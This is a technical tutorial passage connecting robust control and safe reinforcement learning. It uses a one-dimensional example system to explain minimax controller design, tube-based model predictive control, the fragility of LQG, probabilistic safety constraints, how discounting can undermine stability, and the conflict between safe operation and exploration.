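# From robust control to safe reinforcement learning when the environment model is unknown

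## What must a control engineer know to guarantee safety?

Control theory is the mathematical study of how to steer a physical system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, by measuring what it does and adjusting its inputs. Robust control is the branch that deals with imperfect models. The engineer first chooses a set of models that might describe the system, then designs one controller that keeps the system stable and within its limits for every model in that set. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, often starts with no model. A program tries actions, receives rewards, and improves its behaviour from the experience. In safe reinforcement learning, the program must also meet safety requirements during learning, after it, or both.

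Robust control and safe reinforcement learning share the goal of building a system that does its job without doing damage, but they make different assumptions. The guarantee in robust control is a theorem that depends on certain premises. This section starts with the case where the engineer has all of them, to make clear what goes wrong when one is missing.

### One small system

The state of a system is the set of numbers that describe it now. For a pendulum these are its angle and its angular velocity. The input, which reinforcement learners call the action, is what the controller does to the system. A disturbance is an outside influence that the controller does not choose, like a gust of wind. A model is the rule that gives the next state from these three. Almost everything in robust control already shows up in a model with a single number for a state:

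$$x' = ax + u + w$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the desired operating point, $x'$ is that distance one step later, $u$ is the input and $w$ is the disturbance. The number $a$ determines how the system behaves without input or disturbance. With $a = 0.9$, a deviation shrinks by 10 per cent each step, and with $a = 1.3$ it grows by 30 per cent. Suppose the engineer knows only that $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.3 and that $|w|$ never exceeds 0.1. The nominal model, which is the best single guess, has $a = 1.1$.

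*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for both communities, uses the term open-loop control for computing a sequence of inputs beforehand and playing it back. Starting from $x = 1$, the sequence computed from the nominal model is one input of −1.1 followed by zeros. If $a$ is 1.1 and there is no disturbance, the state reaches zero and stays there. If $a$ is 1.3, the state goes to 0.2 and then grows, passing 1 again seven steps later. Closed-loop control, or feedback, computes each input from the state measured at that moment. The feedback law $u = -1.1x$ gives the same first input but keeps correcting the remaining error.

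Stability is the property that the state stays near the operating point or returns to it. Engineers usually prove it with a Lyapunov function, a function $V$ of the state that is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. It works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If $V$ strictly decreases, the state converges. This reduces a claim about infinitely many future steps to an inequality about one step. For the law $u = -1.1x$ without disturbance, take $V = x^2$. Then $V(x') = (a - 1.1)^2 x^2$, which is at most $0.04\,x^2$ for every $a$ in the interval. Because the same $V$ works for every model, this proves robustness as well as stability. Such a function is usually harder to find for nonlinear systems. Vernade and colleagues warn that the engineer is not given a Lyapunov function and that constructing one takes skill and experience.

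Stability alone does not make a system safe, since a car can swerve into oncoming traffic before it returns to the middle of its lane. A state constraint specifies a set that the state must not leave, and an input constraint limits the inputs to what the motors or valves can deliver. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review that put control and reinforcement learning into one notation, lists state constraints, input constraints and stability as the safety requirements of a robot.

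### The worst model in the set

Robust control turns "it must work for every model" into an optimisation problem with two players:

$$\min_{K}\ \max_{a \in [0.9,\,1.3],\ |w_t| \le 0.1}\ J(K, a, w)$$

$K$ is the controller and $J$ is whatever the engineer wants to keep small, for instance the largest $|x|$ that ever occurs. The order matters because the engineer chooses $K$ first, and only then do $a$ and the disturbances take the values that make $J$ largest for that $K$. The maximum is a compact way of writing "for all" and doesn't assume that nature is malicious.

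In the small system the calculation fits in a few lines. A law $u = -kx$ gives $x' = (a-k)x + w$, so each step multiplies the state by $a - k$ before the disturbance acts. The worst multiplier is whichever of $|0.9 - k|$ and $|1.3 - k|$ is larger, and the choice that makes it smallest is the midpoint, $k = 1.1$, with a worst multiplier of 0.2. The state therefore shrinks at least fivefold per step, and then the disturbance adds at most 0.1:

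$$|x'| \le 0.2\,|x| + 0.1$$

From $x = 1$, the bound falls to 0.3, 0.16 and 0.132 in the first three steps and converges to $0.1/(1 - 0.2) = 0.125$. A state that starts within 0.125 of zero never leaves that range. The bound is tight because $a = 1.3$ with a constant disturbance of 0.1 holds the state at exactly 0.125. Designing for the most unstable model, with $k = 1.3$, would raise the worst multiplier to 0.4 and the bound to 0.167, because the control law would overcorrect when $a = 0.9$.

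Without control, one of the two extreme models decays and the other grows without bound, but under the law $u = -1.1x$ both shrink at the same rate. In *Small World Models*, Recht (2026) takes such pairs as evidence that feedback can work despite a very poor model. He also describes the converse, due to the control theorist Karl Åström, in which two systems look the same in open loop but behave completely differently in closed loop, because one of them slightly weakens the frequencies that stabilisation needs. So an engineer cannot judge a model by how well it matches recordings of the uncontrolled system, and must know whether feedback will suppress or amplify the model's errors.

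A controller that learns $a$ by watching the system can guarantee a bound only slightly below 0.125. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) solves this game exactly for controllers that may use the whole history. With the numbers used here and a start from rest, the best possible bound is 0.12. While the state is zero, $a$ multiplies zero, so a disturbance can push the state to 0.1 without revealing anything about $a$. On the next step, every controller faces an error of up to $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ from not knowing $a$, plus a fresh disturbance of 0.1. The fixed law's bound is therefore about 4 per cent larger than the best possible.

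In Ho's result, the best guarantee depends only on the width of the interval, not on how unstable the system is. If $a$ lay between 5.9 and 6.3, where the system is highly unstable, the law $u = -6.1x$ would give 0.125 again, provided the motor were strong enough. But once the interval extends 1 or more to either side of its midpoint, no fixed gain can guarantee a bounded state, and the controller has to adjust its own parameters during operation, as in adaptive control.

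### Planning inside a tube

The law $u = -1.1x$ does not account for limits, but model predictive control does. At each step, a computer plans a sequence of inputs that keeps the system within the limits over a short horizon, applies the first input, and plans again from the resulting state. The plan relies on one model, and the true state will drift from that model's prediction, so if the plan runs right along a limit, the state will eventually cross it.

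The tube-based version, which Brunke and colleagues describe as a common approach, leaves room for the drift. Suppose the small system has the limits $|x| \le 1$ and $|u| \le 1$. The computer keeps a nominal state $z$ that follows the nominal model, $z' = 1.1z + v$, where $v$ is the planned input. The real system receives the planned input plus a correction, $u = v - 1.1(x - z)$. Subtracting the nominal model from the true one gives the gap between the true and nominal states at the next step, $(a - 1.1)x + w$. As long as $|x|$ is at most 1, the size of this gap is at most $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, so the true state stays within a band of half-width 0.3 around the nominal state, called the tube.

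Next the engineer tightens the limits by the size of the tube. The plan must keep $|z|$ within 0.7 instead of 1. The correction can use up to $1.1 \times 0.3 = 0.33$ of the motor's strength, so the plan may use only 0.67. The computer then looks for the optimal plan that stays within these limits and ends in a region from which a simple known law could keep the system safe forever. Here the region $|z| \le 0.6$ and the law $v = -1.1z$ are enough. The computer applies the first planned input plus its correction, then repeats the cycle. Since the plan stays within 0.7 and the true state stays within 0.3 of the plan, $|x|$ stays within 1, as the bound on the gap assumed. If the plan and the true state start at the same point, the guarantee holds at every step by induction.

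The correction term keeps errors from compounding through the unstable nominal model. Without it, the worst gap between truth and plan grows from 0.3 to 0.63, then 0.993, then 1.39, which leaves the plan almost no room three steps ahead and none four steps ahead. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021) explains more generally that feedback stabilises the error, which keeps the tube small and makes the method far less conservative. Some designs use a funnel, a tube that starts narrow and widens with the prediction step, so that they tighten the constraints less in the near future than in the far future. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies a funnel to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum.

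### Why optimal control was not enough

For a while it looked as if engineers might get robustness without designing for it. The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is the controller that minimises the running total of $x^\top Q x + u^\top R u$ for a linear system, where the matrices $Q$ and $R$ weight deviation and effort. The optimal law is a fixed linear feedback. The minimum total from each starting state, seen as a function of that state, is a Lyapunov function, so the optimal controller also stabilises the system. Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, repeats the classic result that the loop stays stable even if the actuator is anywhere from half as strong as the model assumed to arbitrarily stronger.

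The optimal regulator's safety margin assumes that the controller has exact measurements of the full state. Usually it gets only a few noisy measurements, and a Kalman filter, the optimal estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise, estimates the state from them. Combining this filter with the optimal regulator gives the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is also optimal. Whether LQG kept any of the regulator's safety margin was an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed margin.

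The proof is a counterexample with two states, one input and one measurement. Let the true strength of the actuator be $m$ times what the filter assumes. Stability then requires

$$1 + (1 - m)\,d f > 0$$

so $m$ must stay below $1 + 1/(df)$. The numbers $d$ and $f$ are both larger than 4. One grows with the disturbance noise that the designer assumes, the other with the weight that the designer puts on keeping the state small. With both settings at 1, an actuator about 6 per cent too strong destabilises the loop. With both at 10,000, one part in ten thousand is enough. Every controller in this family is optimal for its nominal model. Worse, the two settings that eat up the margin were ones that designers of the time often turned up in the hope of making a design less sensitive.

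Roughly, an LQG controller can fail because its filter predicts the state partly from the inputs the controller has sent. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, the estimate is wrong, and the controller bases its next input on that wrong estimate. Doyle showed that an LQG controller can be optimal without being robust, so the engineer has to check each design separately. This result made robustness a subject of its own, with model error included in the problem from the start. The methods that followed could reduce the fragility in some systems, but as Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, certain systems lack robustness under any controller. The remedy for those is to redesign the machine or put the sensor somewhere better.

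### Small gains and structured errors

The main tool of the new subject rests on a simple thought. Split the closed loop into a part that the engineer knows and a part that stands for the model error, each feeding the other. If a signal that travels once round this loop always comes back smaller than it left, it dies out, and the system is stable. The small system already behaves this way. A disturbance of 0.1 comes round as at most 0.02, then 0.004, and so on, and a steady stream of such disturbances adds up to

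$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + \dots) = 0.125$$

This is the bound from before, reached by another road.

For systems that respond differently to fast and slow signals, "smaller" refers to the gain, the greatest amplification at any frequency. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) presents the small-gain theorem as a necessary and sufficient condition. If the known part has a gain of at most 1, the loop is stable for every stable error with a gain below 1. If the known part amplifies by more than 1 at even one frequency, some error with a gain below 1 makes the loop unstable, and the proof shows how to construct it. Engineers can put that error into a detailed simulation to see its effect.

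The test is exact, but only for a set that contains every error up to a given size. Real errors have structure. For example, a machine may have one motor that is 10 per cent weak and another that is 5 per cent strong, while a command to the first has no effect on the second. Recht gives a two-channel example that shows how much this structure matters. The loop tolerates errors up to size 2 if the error scales both channels by the same factor, but only up to 0.004 if the error may also make one channel affect the other. The controller and the machine are the same in both calculations, so the five-hundredfold difference in the certified margin comes entirely from what the engineer believes can go wrong.

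To use Doyle's structured singular value, $\mu$, the engineer specifies which model errors are possible, and $\mu$ is one over the size of the smallest such error that destabilises the loop. Lall (2001) notes in *Summary and conclusions*, the last lecture of a Stanford course, that computing $\mu$ exactly is NP-hard in general, so engineers work with bounds on it. Testing each channel separately takes less computation but is dangerous, because errors that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together. According to NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025), margins found one loop at a time can be overly optimistic.

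### What the guarantee costs, and what it rests on

A controller designed for every model in the set performs worse on the true model than one designed for that model alone. If the engineer knew that $a$ was 1.1, the tube would need a half-width of only 0.1 and the plan could use the range up to 0.9. Without that knowledge, the plan can use the range only up to 0.7, and a fixed design keeps that limit however long the system runs. NASA's lecture compares two controllers for a simple plant whose model is accurate to 10 per cent for slow signals and less accurate for fast ones. The slower controller passes the robustness test, tolerating errors more than three times the assumed size. The other reacts about five times as fast and is stable on the nominal model, but it fails the test because it acts at frequencies where the model is too inaccurate. Brunke and colleagues make the stronger claim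 that designing for the worst case usually yields poor performance.

This makes the size of the set hard to choose. In the small system, an interval that reaches $h$ to either side of the midpoint gives a bound of $0.1/(1-h)$, which is 0.125 for $h = 0.2$, 0.2 for $h = 0.5$, and 1 for $h = 0.9$. A cautious engineer who keeps widening the interval ends up with a guarantee too weak to use, and at $h = 1$ with none. An interval that is too narrow is worse, because the theorem only covers systems inside the set, and the engineer cannot tell from the mathematics whether the real system is one of them. If $a$ is really 1.4, just outside the set, the law $u = -1.1x$ still works and the bound only loosens to 0.143. If $a$ is 2.2, the deviation grows by a tenth every step.

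The uncertainty set comes partly from what engineers know they have left out of the model. The MIT notes *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, treat a process as a set of possible systems centred on a nominal model. This model is commonly accurate for slow signals and less accurate for fast ones, sometimes because modelling the fast effects was not worth the effort. The rest of the set comes from measuring and testing. *At least it's an ethos?* (Recht, 2026) argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes, rather than from mathematical rigour. That seems too harsh on robust control, since the flaw in LQG was revealed by a short proof and not by expertise, but it is hard to fault as an account of how people come to trust an uncertainty set. Robust control needs knowledge about a system to give a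 guarantee, and it has no way of producing that knowledge. In the small system, the interval from 0.9 to 1.3 was an assumption, and every bound since then has depended on it.

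## How is the same problem written in the language of reinforcement learning?

Take away the interval from 0.9 to 1.3, and the task is still to choose inputs, watch the state and keep the cost low. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly describes the field as "optimal control when the dynamics are unknown", where "dynamics" is another word for the model. With $w$ for the disturbance, his problem reads

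$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N} R(x_t, u_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for one step, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the disturbances, and $\pi$ is the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for a controller. An engineer who knows $f$ can solve this by computation, but a program that doesn't know $f$ has to experiment. In the setting that Recht takes as standard, the program picks a policy, runs it for $L$ steps on a simulator or a real machine, and gets back the states and rewards. After $m$ runs it has used $mL$ steps, and the aim is to find a good policy in few steps. A run that wrecks the machine counts as $L$ steps, the same as any other run, which is reasonable for a simulator but not for an aircraft.

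### From an equation to a probability

Reinforcement learning researchers usually state the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a reward $r(s, a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

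The engineer's equation turns into a transition probability as soon as the disturbance has a probability distribution. Fix the state and the input, draw $w$ many times, and record how often the next state lands in each set $B$:

$$p(B \mid x, u) = \Pr\big(f(x, u, w) \in B\big)$$

In the small system with $a = 1.1$, a state of 1 and an input of −1 give $x' = 0.1 + w$. If $w$ is −0.1, 0 or 0.1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, the next state is 0, 0.1 or 0.2 with the same probabilities. If $w$ is Gaussian, $p$ is a bell curve centred on $ax + u$. Brunke and colleagues treat the two forms as equivalent, and $p$ can also be converted back into $f$. When the state is a single number, one can draw $w$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and let $f$ return the point below which a fraction $w$ of the probability under $p$ lies.

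A gust of wind usually lasts longer than one time step, so the current disturbance helps predict the next one. The position alone is then no longer a Markov state, and the designer has to add the wind to the state.

Vernade and colleagues and *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) both offer dictionaries between the two fields. The main correspondences are these:

| Control theory | Reinforcement learning |
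|---|---|
| state $x$ | state $s$ |
| input $u$ | action $a$ |
| system, or plant | environment |
| controller | policy (the "agent" is whatever follows it) |
| equation $x' = f(x, u, w)$ | transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ |
| cost, to minimise | reward, to maximise |
| cost-to-go | value function, with the sign reversed |
| system identification | model learning |
| model mismatch | gap between simulation and reality |

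Some letters have different meanings in the two fields. In control, $V$ is often a Lyapunov function and $r$ a reference signal that the system should follow, whereas in reinforcement learning they are the value function and the reward. $Q$ is a weight matrix in the linear quadratic regulator and a function that rates actions in reinforcement learning.

The last two rows of the table are looser matches than the others. System identification means fitting a model to recorded data, and Recht stresses that the engineer has to choose the inputs carefully so that the data reveal every part of the system. Vernade and colleagues point out that model-based reinforcement learning usually estimates only what the objective requires. As for mismatch, many learners train in a simulator before they control a real machine, and the simulator then serves as the nominal model. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization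 Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) explicitly takes the transition probabilities of the training environment as the nominal model. A "model-free" learner can therefore still depend on the model programmed into its simulator.

### Value functions and the ways to learn

The return is the discounted sum of rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, and the value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation

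$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s, a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. The action-value function $Q(s, a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s', a')\Big]$$

A program that has $Q$ needs no model in order to act, since it only has to pick the action with the largest $Q$.

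In model-based learning, the program records transitions, fits a model to them (for instance by least squares), and plans with that model, as an engineer would. Recht calls this nominal control when the program plans as though the fitted model were true.

Model-free learning skips the model of the dynamics. In Q-learning, the program updates its table or neural network after every observed transition from $s$ to $s'$, with a step size $\eta$:

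$$Q(s, a) \leftarrow (1 - \eta)\,Q(s, a) + \eta\,\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\Big)$$

The next state that actually occurred stands in for the expectation, so $p$ never appears. Policy-gradient methods get rid of $p$ in another way. They use a randomised policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and only the policy's contain $\theta$. So the gradient of the run's log-probability is

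$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

which the program can compute without knowing anything about the dynamics. It then makes the actions from high-return runs more likely. Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas, with a learned $Q$ (the critic) rating the actions of a learned policy (the actor).

Recht objects to the name "model-free" because picking a form for $Q$ is itself a modelling assumption. He also points out that if the state has $d$ numbers, each transition supplies $d$ equations for fitting a model of the dynamics but only one for fitting $Q$. His experiments on linear systems mostly confirm that fitting $Q$ is at a disadvantage.

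All these methods need data about actions that the current policy wouldn't take, and collecting such data is called exploration. In the small system, suppose the strength of the motor is also unknown, so that $x' = ax + bu + w$. Under the law $u = -1.1x$, the state follows $x' = (a - 1.1b)x + w$, so a system with $a = 1.1$ and $b = 1$ produces exactly the same records as one with $a = 2.2$ and $b = 2$, however long the program runs. Yet under the law $u = -0.5x$, the first system is stable and the second is unstable. To tell them apart, the program has to depart from its law occasionally, for example by adding random inputs.

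Control engineers call this requirement persistent excitation, meaning that the inputs must vary enough to reveal the system's parameters. The requirement can be extreme in reinforcement learning. Vernade and colleagues note that the classical convergence proofs for Q-learning assume that the program tries every action in every state infinitely often. On a physical machine, this would include actions that damage it.

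### A bound becomes a distribution

Writing the problem as an MDP also changes the problem itself, starting with the disturbance. Robust control used only the bound $|w| \le 0.1$, whereas an MDP requires a probability for each value of $w$. The learner doesn't have to know these probabilities, but we have to assume that they exist and stay fixed.

For the small system with $a = 1.3$ and the law $u = -1.1x$, a constant push of 0.1 held the state at 0.125. If $w$ is instead uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and independent from step to step, the long-run standard deviation of the state is only 0.059. A policy that does well on average under this noise may do poorly under a constant push. If the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the magnitude of the state exceeds 0.125 on about one step in thirty and, given enough time, exceeds any limit, so no bound can be guaranteed.

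We can't expect a system with such noise to be stable in the earlier sense. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) studies recurrence, the weaker property that the state keeps returning to a given region, and mentions the expected time to failure as another measure. Both are useful to know about a machine, but neither guarantees that it won't fail soon.

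### Three levels of safety

Safety limits change as well. Brunke and colleagues write each limit as a function $c^j$ that is at most zero when the system is safe. For the limit $|x| \le 1$ this could be $c = |x| - 1$. They then distinguish three levels of safety, and the strongest, Level III, is a hard constraint:

$$c^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every limit } j$$

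This is the promise that the tube in robust control delivers. Level II, the chance constraint, requires the limit to hold with a stated probability:

$$\Pr\big(c^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le 0\big) \ge p^j \quad \text{for every step } k$$

When $p^j = 1$, the probabilistic constraint is the same as the hard constraint. The probability applies to each step separately. If $p^j$ is 0.99 and violations are independent, only 37 per cent of 100-step runs stay within the limit at every step. For 99 per cent of these runs to do so, $p^j$ must be about 0.9999.

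At Level I, the designer only encourages safety. One way is to let the system exceed the limit by some amount $\epsilon_j$ and charge for it:

$$c^j(x_k, u_k, w_k) \le \epsilon_j, \quad \text{with a penalty } l(\epsilon) \text{ added to the cost}$$

The other way is to limit an expected total over the run:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c^j(x_k, u_k, w_k)\right] \le d^j$$

A penalty determines how much safety a policy will give up for other goals. In *Maximum Principles*, Recht (2026) gives the example of a robot that should fetch coffee without running over the dog. The designer assigns a high cost to having no coffee and a higher one to killing the dog. Suppose each minute without coffee costs 1 and killing the dog costs 1,000. The best policy will then take a shortcut that saves five minutes whenever the added risk of killing the dog is below 0.5 per cent. A larger penalty lowers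 the acceptable risk but never to zero.

Constraining the expected total also causes problems. With $c = |x| - 1$, safe steps count as negative, so 99 steps at zero would cancel out one step at $x = 100$. The designer can prevent this by counting 1 for every step outside the limit and 0 for every step inside. But if the constraint then allows an expected total of one violation per run of 100 steps, a policy can meet it either by breaking the limit for a single step in every run, or by staying safe in 99 runs out of 100 and spending the whole of the remaining run outside the limit. The constraint does not distinguish between these two policies, though for most machines the difference is enormous.

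In some problems, only the total matters. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, mention an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. Its consumption on any one stretch of road doesn't matter as long as the sum stays below the battery's capacity. Even then, the expected total is the wrong quantity to limit, because a car whose average consumption just fits the battery will run flat on many trips. They also list a more suitable constraint, which limits the probability that the total exceeds a threshold.

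Expected totals are nevertheless popular, probably because they are convenient. An expected total of costs has the same form as an expected return, so the same value functions and sampling methods can estimate it. Constrained MDPs build on this similarity. Brunke and colleagues place most methods that start without a model of the robot at Level I, while those that start with one typically reach Level II or III.

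### How discounting can undo stability

The MDP's objective does not include stability. The undiscounted linear quadratic regulator still stabilizes the system, because its total cost is finite only if the state goes to zero. With a discount factor below 1, the total cost can be finite even if the state never settles. Vernade and colleagues observe that a reinforcement learner has to encode any preference for stability in the costs, and that the system may still become unstable during learning.

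One reason to discount is that persistent noise adds some cost at every step, so an undiscounted sum over an endless run is usually infinite. One can optimise the average cost per step instead, but Recht notes that this takes considerably more sophisticated analysis, and that discounting gives a simple Bellman equation with the same $Q$ on both sides. He also reports that large discount factors make methods brittle in practice, which is a reason to choose smaller ones.

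Consider the system $x' = 1.2x + u$ with no disturbance. Left alone, it grows by 20 per cent per step. Let the cost of a step be $x^2 + 100u^2$, so that effort is expensive, and let $\gamma = 0.5$. The minimum discounted cost from state $x$ has the form $Px^2$, and the Bellman equation reduces to

$$P = 1 + \frac{0.72\,P \cdot 100}{100 + 0.5P}, \quad \text{or} \quad P^2 + 55P - 200 = 0$$

The positive solution is $P \approx 3.42$. The optimal law is $u = -kx$ with

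$$k = \frac{0.5 \cdot 1.2 \cdot P}{100 + 0.5P} \approx 0.02$$

Under this law $x' \approx 1.18x$, so the state grows by about 18 per cent per step. Starting from $x = 1$, it passes 5 after ten steps and 27 after twenty, and reaches about 3,900 after fifty. The model here is exact and there is enough data, and a perfect learner would still arrive at this policy.

The total cost stays finite because the discount weight shrinks faster than the cost grows. Each step multiplies $x^2$ by 1.39 and the weight by 0.5, so each term of the sum is about 0.70 times the one before. Stabilising the system requires a gain above 0.2, and every linear law with such a gain has a discounted cost of more than 10 from $x = 1$. The optimal law leaves the system unstable and costs only 3.42, while applying no control costs 3.57. Under the optimal law, the value function $3.42x^2$ rises by 39 per cent per step. This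 illustrates the warning in *Stabilization Learning* (2026) that a discounted value function no longer serves directly as a Lyapunov function.

A change of variables explains what has happened. Multiply the state and the input at step $t$ by $\gamma^{t/2}$ and call the results $y$ and $v$. The discounted cost then becomes an ordinary undiscounted cost, but for a different system:

$$y' = \sqrt{\gamma}\,(1.2y + v) \approx 0.85y + 0.71v$$

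This system decays without any control, so heavily penalised control effort is hardly worthwhile. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for linear systems in general, the discounted optimum always stabilises the shrunken system but does not necessarily stabilise the real one.

With $\gamma = 1$ the same costs give a gain of about 0.38 and $x' \approx 0.82x$, which is stable. The switch from unstable to stable occurs at $\gamma = 0.8$. For any system with a single state and a single input, $x' = ax + u$ with $a$ above 1, the switch occurs below $\gamma = 1/a$, whatever the weights in the quadratic cost. A discount factor of 0.99, which is closer to common practice, therefore stabilises every such system that would grow by more than about 1 per cent per step, but it can leave slower growth uncorrected.

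In systems with more states, raising the discount factor can destabilise the optimal loop. De Brusse and colleagues give a two-state example in which the loop is unstable for discount factors between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable on either side. The uncontrolled system is stable, so in that range the optimal controller destabilises it. They also examine tests that certify stability from the value function, which is useful to a learner that has estimated one. One test from the earlier literature certifies their example only for discount factors of 0.97 and above. Their own sufficient condition certifies it from 0.30, still well above the true boundary of 0.12.

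The simplest remedy is a discount factor close enough to 1, but how close depends on the system. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves for the continuous-time problem that at most one solution of the Bellman equation gives a stable loop, and that this solution exists only if the discounting is slow enough. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) uses discounting to find a stabilising controller. It starts from a discount factor so small that the cost is finite even without control, which in the example above means any value below 0.69. It then raises the factor in small steps, adjusting the controller each time, until the controller stabilises the real system.

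One can also change the cost. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the cost around a control Lyapunov function, a function of the state that some control law is known to decrease. It proves that, under stated conditions, the policy that minimizes the discounted cost makes the system stable near the operating point. Finding a control Lyapunov function normally requires a model.

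## What is lost, step by step, as the model is taken away?

The engineer with an interval for $a$ and the learner with no model are two points on a scale of how much is known about the system. A designer may have an exact model, a bounded set of models, a formula with unknown parameters, a bound on how sharply an unknown function can vary, or nothing. Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* distinguishes adaptive feedback, which extracts information about the system while controlling it, from robust feedback and feedback designed for an exact model. Adaptive feedback should cope with more uncertainty than a fixed law because it learns, but how much more depends on what the designer still assumes and what the controller must guarantee.

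### Widening the interval

In the small system $x' = ax + u + w$ from earlier, with $|w| \le 0.1$ and the limit $|x| \le 1$, suppose that $a$ lies within $r$ of 1.1. If $r = 0$, the model is exact, so the law $u = -1.1x$ cancels the dynamics and the next state equals the disturbance, at most 0.1 from zero. Even with an exact model, the engineer has to supply the bound on $w$.

For larger $r$, the best fixed gain is still 1.1, and as before it stabilises every candidate only if $r$ is below 1. Keeping the state within the limit $|x| \le 1$ from any starting point inside it requires a smaller $r$. From $|x| = 1$, the next state can reach $r + 0.1$ in magnitude, so $r$ can be at most 0.9. At $r = 0.95$, the system is stable, but the deviation can grow to nearly 2.

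A learner can handle a wider range of $a$ if it starts closer to zero. Let $r = 3$, so that $a$ is anywhere between −1.9 and 4.1, and let the first state be 0.3. The input $u = -0.33$ puts the next state between −1 and 1 whatever $a$ is. The learner can then estimate $a$ by subtracting the input from the new state and dividing by 0.3. The unknown disturbance makes this estimate wrong by at most $0.1/0.3 = 1/3$, which is accurate enough for a fixed gain to keep the state between −1 and 1 from then on. For instance, if $a$ is 2.6 and the first disturbance is 0.05, the state moves to 0.5, and the learner can bring it within 0.27 of zero on the next step.

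Had it started at 0.5, no first action would have been safe for every candidate. The possible next states would have covered a range 3.2 wide, and the limits are only 2 apart. In general the range is $2r|x| + 0.2$ wide, so a guarantee for the first step requires

$$|x| \le \frac{0.9}{r}$$

This holds for every controller because the learner has observed nothing yet. For $r$ up to 9, the condition is also sufficient for all later steps if the learner always cancels the midpoint of the remaining candidates. The region of safe starts extends to 0.3 at $r = 3$ and to 0.1 at $r = 9$, and shrinks to nothing as $r$ grows.

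A larger distance $|x|$ from zero increases the danger but also tells the learner more about $a$. From state $x$, the next state can miss its target by $r|x| + 0.1$, and the observation determines $a$ to within $0.1/|x|$. This margin is ±1/3 at a distance of 0.3 and ±2 at 0.05, while at zero the observation gives no information about $a$. When $r = 3$, resting at zero is the safest choice, but the learner learns nothing about $a$ there, however long it stays. This is a minimal example of the conflict between safety and exploration. The disturbance $w$ causes the conflict, since without it even a state of 0.001 would reveal $a$ exactly.

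When $r = 12$, even resting at zero is unsafe. A disturbance can push the state to 0.1 without revealing anything about the system, and from there the possible next states span an interval of width 2.6. But a learner that starts at 0.02 is guaranteed to stay safe. Its next state is within 0.34 of zero, and observing that state reduces the uncertainty to ±5 or less, which is small enough to keep every later step safe.

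*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) solves a version of this problem with many state variables. The learner repeatedly picks a starting state and lets the system run for $T$ steps. It may only pick states from which every model consistent with the data so far would keep the system inside the safety region. The set of allowed starting states can only grow as data come in. For an undisturbed linear system with $n$ state variables and $T = 1$, the algorithm either recovers the model from at most $n$ runs or certifies that safe learning is impossible. For unlimited $T$, a single run is generically enough, but this result assumes that every candidate model is already stable.

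The learner in that work can restart the system in any state, which requires someone who can put the machine there. Stanford's lecture slides *Intro to learning; System identification and adaptive control* (2026) classify learning by the number of such restarts. System identification learns from data gathered before operation, and adaptive control has one uninterrupted episode. Reinforcement learning normally has many episodes with a reset before each, but a crashed aircraft cannot be reset.

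When the interval is too wide to guarantee that the state stays within the limit, a learner can still keep the number of violations finite. Ho (2024) proves this in *Control of Unknown Dynamical Systems* for any bounded interval, however large. His learner keeps track of all parameters consistent with the data, picks a central one, and applies the control law that would be right for it. In his scalar example the disturbance can reach 0.37. If the actuator's strength is known and $a$ lies within 3 of zero, his bound allows about 200 steps outside the limit, and this number roughly quadruples when the interval doubles. The same analysis allows the state to reach about 235. These are worst-case bounds and probably loose, but this kind of guarantee suits a thermostat, which can tolerate some violations, better than an aircraft.

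### Parameters of any size

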